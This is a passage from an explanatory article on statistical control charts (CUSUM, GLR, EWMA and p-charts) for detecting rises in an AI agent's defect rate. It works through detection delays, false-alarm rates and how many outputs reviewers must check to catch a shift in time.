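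Statisticians correct for the overshoot by putting a slightly higher threshold into the formulas. For normally distributed data, the usual correction, due to Siegmund, adds 1.166 standard deviations. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it for its simplicity. In the example, adding 4.5 points brings both results within 1% of the exact values. An operator who relies on the formula without a correction will set the threshold somewhat too high, and so get fewer false alarms than intended but a longer delay.

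### Rare defects and the gaps between them

Between defects the score only falls, so the operator can wait until the next defect to update the chart. The operator then adds 14 points to the score and subtracts the number of outputs reviewed since the last defect, counting the new one. This version, called the geometric CUSUM, saves a lot of work when defects are rare. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* gives recommended settings for 18 baseline rates between 0.1% and 4%.

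Some researchers concluded that the geometric version detects shifts sooner. Saccucci and colleagues trace this mainly to an unfair comparison. A geometric chart that starts at zero behaves like a Bernoulli chart that has just seen a defect, which in the example means a start of 13 points. With matching starting scores, the two charts signal on exactly the same output. (Operators sometimes start a chart above zero on purpose, for example after a new release.)

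The third-defect rule for serious defects has the same problem. Its delay of nine or ten days for a doubling of the rate assumed that a fresh count began at the moment of the shift. If the current count has already passed the rule's limit of 200 reviews with no defects, it can no longer signal, and the mean delay grows to about twelve days. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate adds 138 points for each serious defect, subtracts one for each other output, and signals at 500. It takes about nine days to detect the doubling when it starts from zero, its worst position.

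### What "optimal" means

CUSUM has a stronger mathematical guarantee than most control charts, though the guarantee is narrower than it sounds. The difficulty in defining the best chart is that the delay depends on when the shift happens. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no rule with a given ARL0 has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing rules by their worst case instead. For a rule that signals at output T, and a shift that begins at output ν, he looked at

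$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_\nu\!\left[(T-\nu+1)^+ \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\nu-1}\right].$$

The worst-case mean delay is the mean delay in detecting a shift when both the time of the shift and the outputs before it are as unfavourable as possible. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst-case mean delay when ARL0 is very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the smallest value exactly, for any ARL0 that the chart can be set to.

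A CUSUM is slowest on average to detect a shift that begins when its score is zero. The delays in the table above assume that start, so they are worst-case means. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this measure pessimistic, because the score will often be above zero already. Moshe Pollak's alternative averages over the outputs before the shift and takes the worst case only over the timing of the shift. By that measure, CUSUM is close to optimal, but not exactly optimal, when false alarms are rare. Allowing for the usual spread of scores seems to make only a modest difference in practice. It changed the delays by at most about 15% in the example that Saccucci and colleagues worked through.

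The proof also assumes that the outputs are independent and that p0 and p1 are known. A chart with the shortest possible delay for a shift to 10% may not be best for a shift to 7% or 30%. For very large shifts, a Shewhart chart is optimal in the same sense, since it is a CUSUM with an extreme value of k. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) notes that a better rule may exist for an operator who knows something about when shifts happen.

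Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, runs the chart on ratings that bitcoin traders give one another, scored as positive or not. Butt argues that because the ratings are binary, Moustakides's result holds exactly. But the chart is tuned to a fall from 90% positive ratings to 70%, and the simulated frauds produced other rates as well. A bad rating also adds only 1.1 to the score and the threshold is 3.0, so a trader needs at least three ratings before the chart can signal, and the median trader had two. An operator who runs a separate chart for each customer of an agent could easily have the same problem.

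### When the size of the shift is unknown

Nobody knows in advance how badly an agent will degrade, so p1 is a choice about which shifts to catch fastest. Mousavi and Reynolds treat it as a tuning setting and say that its exact value isn't critical. A badly wrong value does matter, though. For example, a chart tuned to 20% adds 8 points for a defect, subtracts one for a good output, and has a threshold of 42 and an ARL0 of 259 days. When the rate rises to 20%, this chart signals after 49 reviews on average, compared with 61 for the chart tuned to 9.8%. When the rate rises to 7.5%, it takes 18 days instead of 7.6, which is even slower than the p-chart. Tuning for the smallest shift worth catching therefore looks safer, because the chart will still catch larger ones quickly.

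To detect both small and large shifts quickly, an operator can run the two charts side by side and act on an alarm from either. Together they could give a false alarm as often as every 122 days. Raising the first threshold by 14 points and the second by 4 roughly doubles each chart's ARL0, which restores the original false-alarm rate. Detection then takes about 35 more reviews for a shift to 10% and about 5 more for a shift to 20%.

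The generalized likelihood ratio chart avoids choosing p1 at all. It considers every possible starting point ν for a shift, estimates the new defect rate from the outputs since then, and keeps the starting point with the strongest evidence:

$$G_t = \max_{\nu}\; n_\nu\left[\hat p_\nu\ln\frac{\hat p_\nu}{p_0} + (1-\hat p_\nu)\ln\frac{1-\hat p_\nu}{1-p_0}\right].$$

Here n_ν is the number of outputs since ν, and p̂_ν is the share of them that are defective. A chart for detecting deterioration uses only starting points where p̂_ν is above p0.

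The earlier series had 5, 3, 6, 4, 9, 8, 10 and 12 defects in eight days of 100 reviews each. Assuming the shift began on day 5 gives an estimated rate of 9.75% and a score of 7.5, higher than the 5.7 for a start on day 4 or the 6.2 for a start on day 6. So the chart indicates whether the rate changed, and estimates when it changed and to what value.

This chart's weakness is that very small samples can produce high scores. After two defects in a row, the estimated rate since the first of them is 100%, and the score is 2 ln 20, or about 6.0. That would exceed the CUSUM's threshold of 5.67, even though a stable agent produces two defects in a row about once every 420 reviews. The operator has to raise the threshold, limit the estimated rate, or ignore starting points with too few outputs after them.

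Gomon and colleagues introduced a similar chart for patient survival in *CGR-CUSUM* (2022). They generally prefer it to a chart with a fixed guess, since a wrong guess can cause long delays, but they warn that it can be unstable early on and unreliable for hospitals with few patients. The test that Ross, Tasoulis and Adams present in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) doesn't need a known baseline either. It takes the total number of defects as given and considers only how they divide before and after each possible change, so the unknown p0 drops out of the calculation. In simulations, it performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given both rates.

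### Estimating when the shift began

An ordinary CUSUM also estimates when the shift began. Its score equals the largest total evidence over all possible starting points, and the best starting point is the output just after the last zero. In the eight-day series, an operator who updates the score once a day gets zeros through day 4 and then 26, 38, 78 and 146. The alarm comes on day 8. The last zero is on day 4, so the estimated start of the shift is the beginning of day 5, which matches the retrospective analysis.

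Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, studied how accurate this estimate is. In simulations with normally distributed data, the last zero missed the true time of change by about three observations on average when the shift was one standard deviation, and by ten to twelve when it was half a standard deviation. The estimate is too late if a shifted agent has a lucky run that returns the score to zero, and too early if the score is already above zero by chance when the shift begins. Early estimates are the main problem when the shift is much larger than the chart was tuned for, because the score then rarely returns to zero after the shift. With a shift two and a half times the expected size, Wu's estimates were about six observations too early on average.

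For the running example, Wu's approximation suggests a typical error of about 90 reviewed outputs, or nearly a day. An engineer looking for the cause should therefore check every change made within a day or two of the last zero, including those made shortly after it.

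## How does an EWMA chart work, and which of the three charts detects a shift soonest?

An EWMA chart plots a running average of the daily results that gives older days less weight. Like a CUSUM, it combines evidence from many days, but it never restarts from zero. Roberts estimated the chart's run lengths by simulation in 1959. Lucas and Saccucci calculated them with a Markov chain in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (1990) and turned the results into design tables.

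### Averaging with fading weights

Let x_t be the percentage of day t's reviewed outputs that are defective. The operator starts the average at the baseline, z₀ = p0, and updates it every day:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}.$$

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the newest day's result. If λ is 0.2, today's result has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%, while a result from ten days ago has about 2%. If λ is 1, the average is today's result and the chart becomes a p-chart.

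When the daily results are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\sigma_z^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right].$$

The term in square brackets soon approaches 1. In the running example, σ is 2.18 percentage points, so with λ at 0.2 the EWMA has a long-run standard deviation of 0.73 points, the same as a plain average of nine days.

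The alarm limits lie at p0 ± Lσ_z, and the operator chooses L to get the desired ARL0. Someone who watches only for increases in the example can use an L of 2.56, which puts the limit at 6.86%. False alarms then come about every 235 days, close to the 234 days of the p-chart and the 232 of the CUSUM. The figure comes from the same kind of equation as the CUSUM's. If M(z) is the mean number of days to an alarm when the average is z, and P(k) is the chance of k defects in a day, then

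$$M(z) = 1 + \sum_{k} P(k)\,M(0.8z+0.2k),$$

where M is zero above the limit. The average can take far more values than a CUSUM score, so the EWMA figures here come from a grid of values and are approximate.

The eight days of results used earlier give the following averages, if the chart has been running for some time and stood at 5% the day before:

| Day | Defects in 100 reviews | EWMA (%) |
|---|---|---|
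| 1 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.70 |
| 5 | 9 | 5.56 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 10 | 6.84 |
| 8 | 12 | 7.87 |

The average is just below the limit on day 7 and passes it on day 8, the same day that the p-chart and the CUSUM pass theirs. Its value on day 8 is well below 9.75%, the estimated rate since the shift, because results from before day 5 make up 41% of its weight.

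A newly started chart needs the term in square brackets. With the long-run limit, the chart would need 15 defects to raise an alarm on the first day. The exact limit for that day is 6.1%, and 11 defects are enough to exceed it.

### Choosing λ and L

A small λ smooths out more noise, so the chart detects small shifts sooner, but it also gives less weight to each new point, so the chart reacts more slowly to large shifts. Lucas and Saccucci calculated the mean delays for normally distributed data with an ARL0 of 500 points. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay is 29 points with λ at 0.05 and 89 with λ at 0.5. For a shift of three standard deviations, it is 3.5 points with the smaller λ and 1.9 with the larger.

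They recommend that operators first choose an ARL0 and the shift they most need to detect, then look up the λ and L that detect it fastest, and then check the delays for other shifts. At an ARL0 of 500, the best λ is 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one, about 0.36 for two and nearly 0.7 for three. In the running example, a rise from 5% to 7.5% is a shift of 1.15 standard deviations in the daily result. For that shift, with false alarms about twice as frequent as in that table, their figures suggest a λ near 0.2.

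Another proposal was to choose the λ that best forecasts the next value from past data. Lucas and Saccucci disagreed, because the chart has to guard against future shifts, which the past data may not contain. Practitioners commonly use a λ between 0.05 and 0.25 (Lafatzi and Rakitzis, 2022, *Two-Sided EWMA Charts for Monitoring Double Bounded Processes*).

Lafatzi and Rakitzis find L by simulation, raising it by 0.001 at a time until the mean time to a false alarm matches the target. They monitor continuous proportions such as humidity, but an operator should follow the same steps for defect counts, because an L taken from tables for normal data is too low for skewed counts. In the example, the L from the tables would be about 2.4 instead of 2.56.

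### Inertia

An average that is low when a shift begins has further to climb, an effect statisticians call inertia. In the eight-day series, two good days had pulled the average down to 4.70% by day 4. If it had been at 5%, it would have reached 6.99% on day 7 and raised the alarm a day earlier.

A longer run of good days can delay the EWMA's alarm further. If the average has drifted down to 3.5%, even a day with 20 defects would not raise an alarm, although 12 are enough on the p-chart. If the defect rate then doubles to 10%, the EWMA takes about four days to signal on average, compared with 2.8 days when the average starts at 5%. The p-chart takes 3.4 days regardless of earlier results, and the CUSUM avoids the problem by restarting at zero.

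Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024) describe inertia as a major concern for engineers and statisticians. Lucas and Saccucci were less worried. They examined the worst case for a chart with limits on both sides, where the average is at the lower limit when the rate shifts upward. For a shift of two standard deviations, the mean delay in that case was 6.3 points, compared with 4.0 in ordinary running. They called the worst-case delays "slightly larger" and the situation highly unlikely. The 57% increase seems more than slight, but they were right that the average rarely reaches the lower limit in a stable process. In the example, chance alone takes it below 3.5% on only one or two days in a hundred.

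A low average stops being rare if the agent improves and nobody sets a new baseline. If a better prompt cuts the defect rate to 3%, for example, the average settles around 3% and has further to climb to reach the limit after a later fault. The operator can avoid this by resetting the average to p0 whenever it falls below p0, much as the CUSUM restarts at zero. The limit then has to be slightly higher to keep the same ARL0, and the chart no longer records improvements.

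### The three charts on normal data

A fair comparison of detection speed requires equal false alarm rates, and published tables don't always have them. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these mean delays, in plotted points, for normally distributed data and charts with limits on both sides:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
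| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart and the EWMA chart with λ = 0.4 have the same ARL0, so their detection delays are directly comparable. The EWMA chart detects a shift of one standard deviation in less than a third of the time the Shewhart chart takes, and it is slower only for shifts larger than three standard deviations.

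The other two charts give a false alarm every 465 points, compared with every 370 for the Shewhart chart. This stricter setting slows their detection slightly, yet they still detect the one-standard-deviation shift in 10 points, while the Shewhart chart takes 44. Lucas and Saccucci compared a Shewhart chart and an EWMA chart (λ = 0.2) with the same ARL0 of 500. The Shewhart chart took 55 points to detect the same shift, and the EWMA chart took 10.5.

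Defect counts show the same pattern. For a count that averages 4 per sample, the textbook compares a CUSUM with a Shewhart chart. If the average rises to 5, the CUSUM takes 30 samples to signal and the Shewhart chart takes 73, even though the CUSUM gives fewer false alarms. If the average jumps to 10, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2.4 samples against 2.6. The textbook also describes a Motorola factory that counted one type of wire break in samples of 16 wires. A CUSUM signalled an increase at the tenth sample and the factory's Shewhart chart at the fourteenth. This result agrees with the calculations, though it comes from a single series.

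### The three charts on the running example

The next table repeats the comparison for the agent with a baseline defect rate of 5% and 100 reviews a day. It includes two CUSUMs tuned differently, and every chart has an ARL0 of about 23,400 reviewed outputs.

| True defect rate | p-chart | CUSUM tuned to 10% | CUSUM tuned to 7.5% | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (days to a false alarm) | 234 | 232 | 232 | 235 |
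| 6% | 60 | 38 | 27 | 23 |
| 7.5% | 14 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

For a rise to 7.5%, the EWMA and both CUSUMs take about half as long to signal as the p-chart. At this agent's volume of 1,000 tasks a day, that prevents roughly 160 to 190 extra defects. For a rise to 20%, all the charts signal within about a day.

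The EWMA detects small shifts sooner than the first CUSUM mostly because of its tuning. A CUSUM tuned to 7.5% detects them nearly as soon. Both CUSUMs also gain up to half a day by updating after every review, which is longer than most of the differences between them and the EWMA.

In *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021), Knoth, Woodall and colleagues found this kind of unfair comparison throughout the research on newer charts. Many of those charts feed the output of one chart into another, or average an average. Their inventors typically compared them with a standard chart that had the same λ, although the extra averaging made the new chart behave like one with a smaller λ. When Knoth and colleagues adjusted λ to match, the new charts' advantages mostly disappeared. For example, a plain EWMA with λ at 0.23 detected every shift sooner than a scheme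 that raised an alarm after two successive points of an EWMA with λ at 0.25 fell outside its limits.

### Counting reviews instead of points

Published detection delays are usually counted in plotted points, which can mislead when one chart plots more often than another. In the textbook's normally distributed data, a Shewhart chart of single measurements takes 44 points to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If each point averages five measurements, the chart takes 4.5 points, or 22 measurements. A CUSUM chart needs about 10 measurements.

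An operator can produce a more extreme case with the example. Suppose the p-chart has one point a week, based on 700 reviews, and raises an alarm at 47 or more defects. Its false alarms come about every 250 days, slightly less often than the daily chart's. The defect rate then rises to 7.5% at the start of a week:

| Chart | Mean delay in points | Mean delay in reviewed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly p-chart | 1.2 | 870 |
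| Daily p-chart | 14 | 1,400 |
| CUSUM tuned to 7.5%, updated after every review | 670 | 670 |

The CUSUM detects the shift with the fewest reviews, although it takes by far the most points and the weekly chart takes by far the fewest. Counting reviewed outputs also shows how much reviewing is needed, and the count converts directly into days. A delay in points means little unless we know how many outputs go into each point and how often the chart raises a false alarm over the same number of outputs.

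The weekly chart detects this shift sooner than the daily p-chart. Lucas and Saccucci point out that a Shewhart chart can be tuned to a particular shift by putting more measurements into each point. But this tuning can make it slower to detect other shifts. If the rate rises to 10%, the weekly chart takes a full week to signal, while the daily chart takes 3.4 days. Ross and colleagues consider the p-chart a poor fit for outputs that arrive one at a time, and a CUSUM doesn't require choosing a batch size.

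### Shifts that begin long after the chart

The delays so far assume that the rate shifts on the day the chart starts, when the score is at zero or the average is at p0. Statisticians call this the zero-state delay. Most agents break after the chart has been running for weeks. For a shift that begins at point τ and an alarm at point T, the relevant figure is

$$D_\tau = E_\tau\left[T-\tau+1 \mid T \ge \tau\right],$$

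the mean delay given that no false alarm came first. As τ grows, D_τ approaches a fixed value called the steady-state delay. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Roberts and distinguishes a second version, in which false alarms may occur before the shift and the operator restarts the chart after each one.

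The timing of the shift makes little difference for the standard charts. Lucas and Saccucci compared an EWMA and a CUSUM that both had a zero-state ARL0 of 465 points. When a shift of one standard deviation was present from the start, the EWMA detected it in an average of 10.1 points and the CUSUM in 10.4. In the steady state, the CUSUM was slightly faster, at 9.6 points compared with 9.8. By then the CUSUM's score is often above zero, which can only speed detection, while the EWMA's average may be on the opposite side of the baseline from the shift, which slows it.

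For some other charts, the delay depends heavily on when the shift happens. A progressive mean chart averages all the data since monitoring began and gives every day the same weight. If the operator in the example uses one with three-sigma limits and the defect rate doubles on the first day, the average will typically pass the limit on the second day. If the rate doubles after 100 stable days, that takes about two weeks, because the old results outnumber the new ones. A comparison based on the zero-state delay would make this chart look excellent. Knoth and colleagues reject several newer charts for this reason, including some that give old data more weight than new data.

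The CUSUM's zero-state delay is its worst case, so a history of good outputs can't make detection slower than that. With an EWMA, such a history can push the delay past its zero-state value unless the operator resets low averages.

### Gradual and intermittent faults

All these comparisons assume that the defect rate jumps to a new level and stays there. If it instead climbs steadily from 5% to 10% over 30 days, as it might when the documents an agent searches go out of date, the p-chart takes about 18 days on average to signal, and the EWMA with λ at 0.2 takes about two weeks. The EWMA's lead is proportionally smaller than for a sudden rise to 7.5%, because the rate has barely risen in the early days and neither chart has much to detect. An EWMA also trails a steady climb by (1 − λ)/λ days, which is four days here. A smaller λ reduces the noise in the average but lengthens this lag.

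The p-chart is the most likely of the three to detect a short fault. Suppose a search tool fails for one day, doubling the defect rate to 10%, and the rate returns to normal the next day. The p-chart has a 30% chance of signalling that day. The EWMA, starting from 5%, has about a 7% chance, because it takes 15 defects in one day to push the average over the limit. The CUSUM tuned to a 10% defect rate has about a 10% chance if its score starts at zero.

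If the tool fails for a day every week, the charts with memory still do badly. A week after a bad day, an EWMA with λ at 0.2 retains only about a fifth of that day's effect. A CUSUM score falls by about 30 points on a normal day, so it usually returns to zero before the next failure. Little evidence therefore carries over from one failure to the next in either chart, and the p-chart is likely to catch the fault several weeks sooner. The data still contain the evidence, but using it would require a chart that looks for a weekly pattern.

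### Combining two charts

One way to detect both small and large shifts is to run two CUSUMs with different tunings. Another is to add Shewhart limits on each point, as Lucas proposed for the CUSUM in 1982 and Lucas and Saccucci later did for the EWMA. The CUSUM or EWMA detects small lasting shifts, and the Shewhart limits detect large ones immediately.

The Shewhart limit has to be wider than usual, or it will add too many false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci suggest placing it 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations from the baseline for an EWMA with an ARL0 of 500. In the running example, four standard deviations come to 13.7%, so the operator would raise an alarm on any day with 14 or more defects. This rule alone gives a false alarm about once in 2,200 days, and adding it to the EWMA shortens the time between false alarms from about 235 days to about 215.

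The extra rule mainly protects against inertia, the EWMA's slowness to signal a rise after it has drifted low. Suppose the average is down to 3.5% when a fault raises the defect rate to 20%. The EWMA alone signals on the first day only if there are at least 21 defects, which has a 44% chance of happening. The extra rule raises the chance of a first-day signal to 95%. If the average starts at 5%, the EWMA alone already has a 92% chance, so the rule adds little.

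There is less reason to add a Shewhart limit to the CUSUM here than in a factory that measures one batch at a time, because a CUSUM that updates after every review can signal in the middle of a day. It already detects a rise to 20% in 0.6 days. A Shewhart limit at 14 defects would help slightly with one-day faults. A limit at 12 would help more but would nearly double the rate of false alarms.

Lucas and Saccucci also advise against the combined scheme for processes that produce occasional wild values, because each one triggers the Shewhart limit. Their alternative leaves a single extreme point out of the average and raises an alarm only if the next point is extreme too. They don't recommend it for routine use, since extreme points are a sign of trouble. An operator whose agent had 25 defects yesterday would want to know why, even if today looks normal.

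Lucas and Saccucci found so little practical difference between the EWMA and the CUSUM that they would choose on other grounds, and would keep whichever chart an organisation already uses. For an agent's operator, the EWMA has the advantage of plotting a defect rate, which a manager can read without learning a scoring system. The last point at which the CUSUM was zero gives an estimate of when the shift began, which is more useful to the engineer who has to find the cause.

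## How many outputs must be reviewed to catch a shift in time?

The delays calculated so far assume 100 reviews a day. An operator planning a review budget instead needs to know how many reviews will catch a given shift by a given deadline.

Let V be the number of outputs the agent produces each day, so reviewers check fV of them. If the chart needs D reviewed outputs on average to signal a shift, then

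$$\text{delay in days} = \frac{D}{fV}, \qquad \text{extra defects} = (p_1-p_0)V\cdot\frac{D}{fV} = \frac{D\,(p_1-p_0)}{f}.$$

To meet an average delay of T days, the operator needs a review fraction of

$$f = \frac{D}{VT}.$$

In the running example, a CUSUM tuned to a rise from 5% to 10% needs about 240 reviews to detect the shift. At a review fraction of 10%, collecting them takes 2.4 days, and the agent makes about 120 extra defects in that time. The volume V cancels out of the formula for extra defects, so an agent with ten times the traffic and the same D and f makes the same number of extra defects before the alarm, but in a tenth of the time.

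Halving the reviews to 50 a day raises the delay from 2.4 days to 4.2, which is less than double because D also falls, to about 210 reviews. D depends on how often the operator accepts a false alarm. With only 11,700 reviews in 234 days, the operator can lower the threshold and still get one false alarm in that period.

### Shift size, deadline and daily reviews

D depends on how much evidence one output provides about the shift. That quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence I₁ from the CUSUM formulas, and for a small shift it is approximately

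$$I_1 \approx \frac{(p_1-p_0)^2}{2\,p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a theorem that applies to every chart. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable delay approaches ln(ARL0)/I₁. So D grows roughly as p0(1 − p0)/(p1 − p0)², and halving the shift about quadruples the reviews. The theorem is useful for this scaling but not for planning, because it leaves out constants that matter at realistic false alarm rates. With an ARL0 of 23,400, it gives 487 reviews for a rise to 10%, twice what the CUSUM takes.

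The CUSUM approximations give usable numbers. Let T₀ be the mean number of days between false alarms. Setting ARL0 to fVT₀ and ARL1 to fVT, and dividing one formula by the other, gives

$$\frac{e^h-h-1}{h+e^{-h}-1} = \frac{T_0}{T}\cdot\frac{I_0}{I_1}.$$

I₀ and I₁ are nearly equal for small shifts, so the threshold h depends mostly on the ratio of T₀ to T. With a false alarm every 234 days, h is about 4.7 for a one-week deadline and about 7 for a one-day deadline. These values already include the correction for overshoot. The daily number of reviews is then fV ≈ (h − 1)/(I₁T).

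The table applies this to an agent with 1,000 outputs a day and a baseline error rate of 5%. Each entry is about how many outputs must be reviewed per day to detect the shift in that row with the stated average delay, using a CUSUM tuned to that shift.

| Defect rate after the shift | One week | Three days | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 560 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 7.5% | 94 | 280 | out of reach |
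| 10% | 26 | 76 | 290 |
| 15% | 7 | 22 | 84 |

"Out of reach" means that the chart would miss the deadline even if reviewers checked every output. With full review, the average delay is 1.06 days for a rise to 7.5%, just over the deadline, and 4.5 days for a rise to 6%. The operator can meet the deadline only by getting more traffic or accepting more false alarms.

Halving the shift from 5 points to 2.5 raises the number of reviews needed to detect it within a week from 26 a day to 94, a factor of 3.6. The factor is smaller when ARL0 is a fixed number of outputs. In simulations by Ross and colleagues with an ARL0 of about 500 outputs, a CUSUM took 19.5 observations to detect a rise from 10% to 30% and 43.9, or 2.3 times as many, to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. The rule that halving the shift quadruples the reviews is a fair guide when the operator fixes both the deadline and the false alarm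 interval in days, but it overstates the number of reviews needed in other cases.

Detecting a shift within a day instead of a week takes about eleven times as many reviews per day. The increase is more than sevenfold because more daily reviews create more chances of a false alarm in the same 234 days, so the threshold has to be higher.

These are average delays, and individual delays vary a lot. In the simulations of the rise from 10% to 20%, the mean delay was 43.9 observations, with a standard deviation of 35.2. With 26 reviews a day, roughly four in ten shifts to 10% would still be undetected after a week. Catching nine in ten of them within a week would take about 55 reviews a day.

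The operator can instead set a limit on extra defects. To keep them to 100 on average, the operator has to catch a shift to 10% within two days, which takes about 127 reviews a day. A shift to 7.5% takes four days to cause that many extra defects, and catching it in that time takes about 195 reviews a day. By this standard, the smaller shift needs only about 50% more daily reviews than the larger one.

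A false alarm interval of 234 days isn't very informative for an agent that will be replaced much sooner. In *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, Tran (2026) makes this point about short production runs, where the average run length isn't very informative because the process ends after a limited number of inspections. If the operator replaces the agent every 30 days, a 234-day interval gives each version a 12% chance of a false alarm. An operator who accepts a 25% chance could shorten the interval to about 104 days, and would then need 18 reviews a day instead of 26 to catch a doubling of the error rate within a week.

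### When the agent becomes more reliable

Suppose the agent improves until only 0.5% of its outputs are defective, and the operator still wants to know if the defect rate doubles. For a doubling, p1 − p0 equals p0, so the expression for D reduces to about (1 − p0)/p0. A tenfold drop in the defect rate therefore requires roughly ten times as many reviews.

| | 5% to 10% | 0.5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
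| Reviews to detect the doubling (ARL0 of 23,400) | 240 | 1,400 |
| Days to detect it at 100 reviews a day | 2.4 | 14 |
| Extra defects by then | 120 | 70 |
| Daily reviews for a one-week average delay | 26 | 270 |

The first row grows by a factor of six rather than ten because ARL0 is the same number of outputs in both columns. A given number of outputs contains fewer defects when the agent is reliable, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm and the threshold can be lower.

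The number of extra defects falls even though the delay is six times as long. A chart signals after reviewers have seen about 12 extra defects in the first case and 7 in the second, and a reliable agent takes longer to produce them. Users see fewer bad outputs before the signal.

Whether the operator can review fewer outputs therefore depends on the purpose of the reviews. About 44 reviews a day are enough to limit the harm from a doubling to 120 extra defects, as before the improvement, though the doubled rate would then go unnoticed for 24 days on average. To detect a doubling within a week, the operator would have to increase the number of reviews to 270 a day. Faster detection makes sense where a doubling is an early sign of something worse, or where each defect does more harm because people have stopped checking the agent's work.

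Many faults add about the same number of errors whatever the baseline error rate. A broken search tool that spoils one output in twenty will spoil about as many for a good agent as for a mediocre one, and the rise is easier to detect when the baseline is low. About six reviews a day would catch a rise from 0.5% to 5.5% within a week, while a rise from 5% to 10% would take 26 a day. A more reliable agent therefore needs less review to catch large faults of this kind, but not to catch small relative declines.

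An operator who keeps the old baseline after an agent improves may be unable to detect a later decline in performance. Ross and colleagues ran a CUSUM designed for a baseline of 20% on data whose rate had risen from 10% to 20%. It took 497 observations to signal, about as long as a false alarm would take, because the new rate matched the chart's baseline. Similarly, if an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and then returns to 5%, a chart still set to a 5% baseline would miss the return.

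### Small samples often, or large samples seldom

A team that can review 700 outputs a week could review 100 every day or 700 of Sunday's outputs. The table compares the mean detection delays, in days, for a shift that begins at the start of a randomly chosen day. The Sunday chart is the weekly p-chart from the earlier comparison, which signals at 47 or more defects. The CUSUM is the one tuned to 7.5%.

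| Defect rate after the shift | 700 reviews on Sundays, p-chart | 100 a day, p-chart | 100 a day, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 5.7 | 14 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The Sunday sample is large enough to detect a small shift at the first or second attempt, so it does at least as well as the daily CUSUM in the first row. But its average delay is at least four days, because the operator waits that long on average for the next Sunday. For a rise to 20%, the wait allows about 600 extra defects, compared with 120 for the CUSUM. The Sunday sample also misses a fault that lasts from Tuesday to Thursday, and Sunday's tasks may differ from those of a working day.

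With a CUSUM, then, splitting the reviews into small frequent samples costs little for small shifts and saves a lot for large ones.

The main argument for large, infrequent samples is that each round of review has a fixed overhead, such as the time a specialist needs to set other work aside and load the agent's logs. In the model in *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012), the best interval between samples grows as the cost of each sample rises, and is as short as possible when samples cost nothing.

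### Waiting for the verdict

The formula D/(fV) assumes that reviewers judge an output as soon as the agent produces it. If verdicts arrive L days later, the delay becomes

$$\frac{D}{fV} + L,$$

and only T − L days of the deadline are left for collecting evidence. With a lag of two days, catching a rise to 10% within a week takes about 40 reviews a day instead of 26. For a rise to 7.5%, it takes about 146 instead of 94. With a lag of a full day, no amount of reviewing meets a one-day deadline.

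The lag may come from a queue of unreviewed outputs or from the task itself. A reviewer can check a summary at once, but a mistake in a program the agent wrote may appear only when someone runs it. At a defect rate of 10%, each day of lag adds 50 extra defects, whatever chart the operator uses. With 50 reviews a day, the mean delay for this shift is 4.2 days. Clearing a two-day queue saves as much time as more than doubling the number of daily reviews.

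### Choosing the budget by cost

The deadlines above are arbitrary. Economic design instead chooses the sample size, sampling interval and control limits that minimise the total cost of running the process. Duncan published the first such model in 1956, for Shewhart charts, and Lorenzen and Vance proposed a general version in 1986. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* presents a similar model for the p-chart that allows for several possible levels of deterioration.

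The models follow the process through a repeating cycle. It runs normally until something shifts it, the chart signals, someone finds and repairs the cause, and the cycle starts again. If the process keeps running during the search, and costs are counted from the level of normal running, the cost per hour in Lorenzen and Vance's model is

$$\frac{C_1B + C_FN_F + C_R}{M+B} + \frac{a+bn}{t}, \qquad B = t\cdot ARL_1 - \tau + n\,t_s + t_r.$$

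M is the mean time from a repair to the next shift, and B is the mean time from a shift to its repair. C₁ is the hourly loss while the process is shifted, C_F is the cost of a false alarm, N_F is the mean number of false alarms per cycle, and C_R is the cost of a repair. Each sample of n items, taken every t hours, costs a + bn. In the formula for B, ARL1 counts samples, τ is the mean time from the last sample before the shift to the shift (about t/2), t_s is the time to measure and chart one item, and t_r is the time to find and repair the cause. The term n t_s corresponds to the wait for a verdict in agent review.

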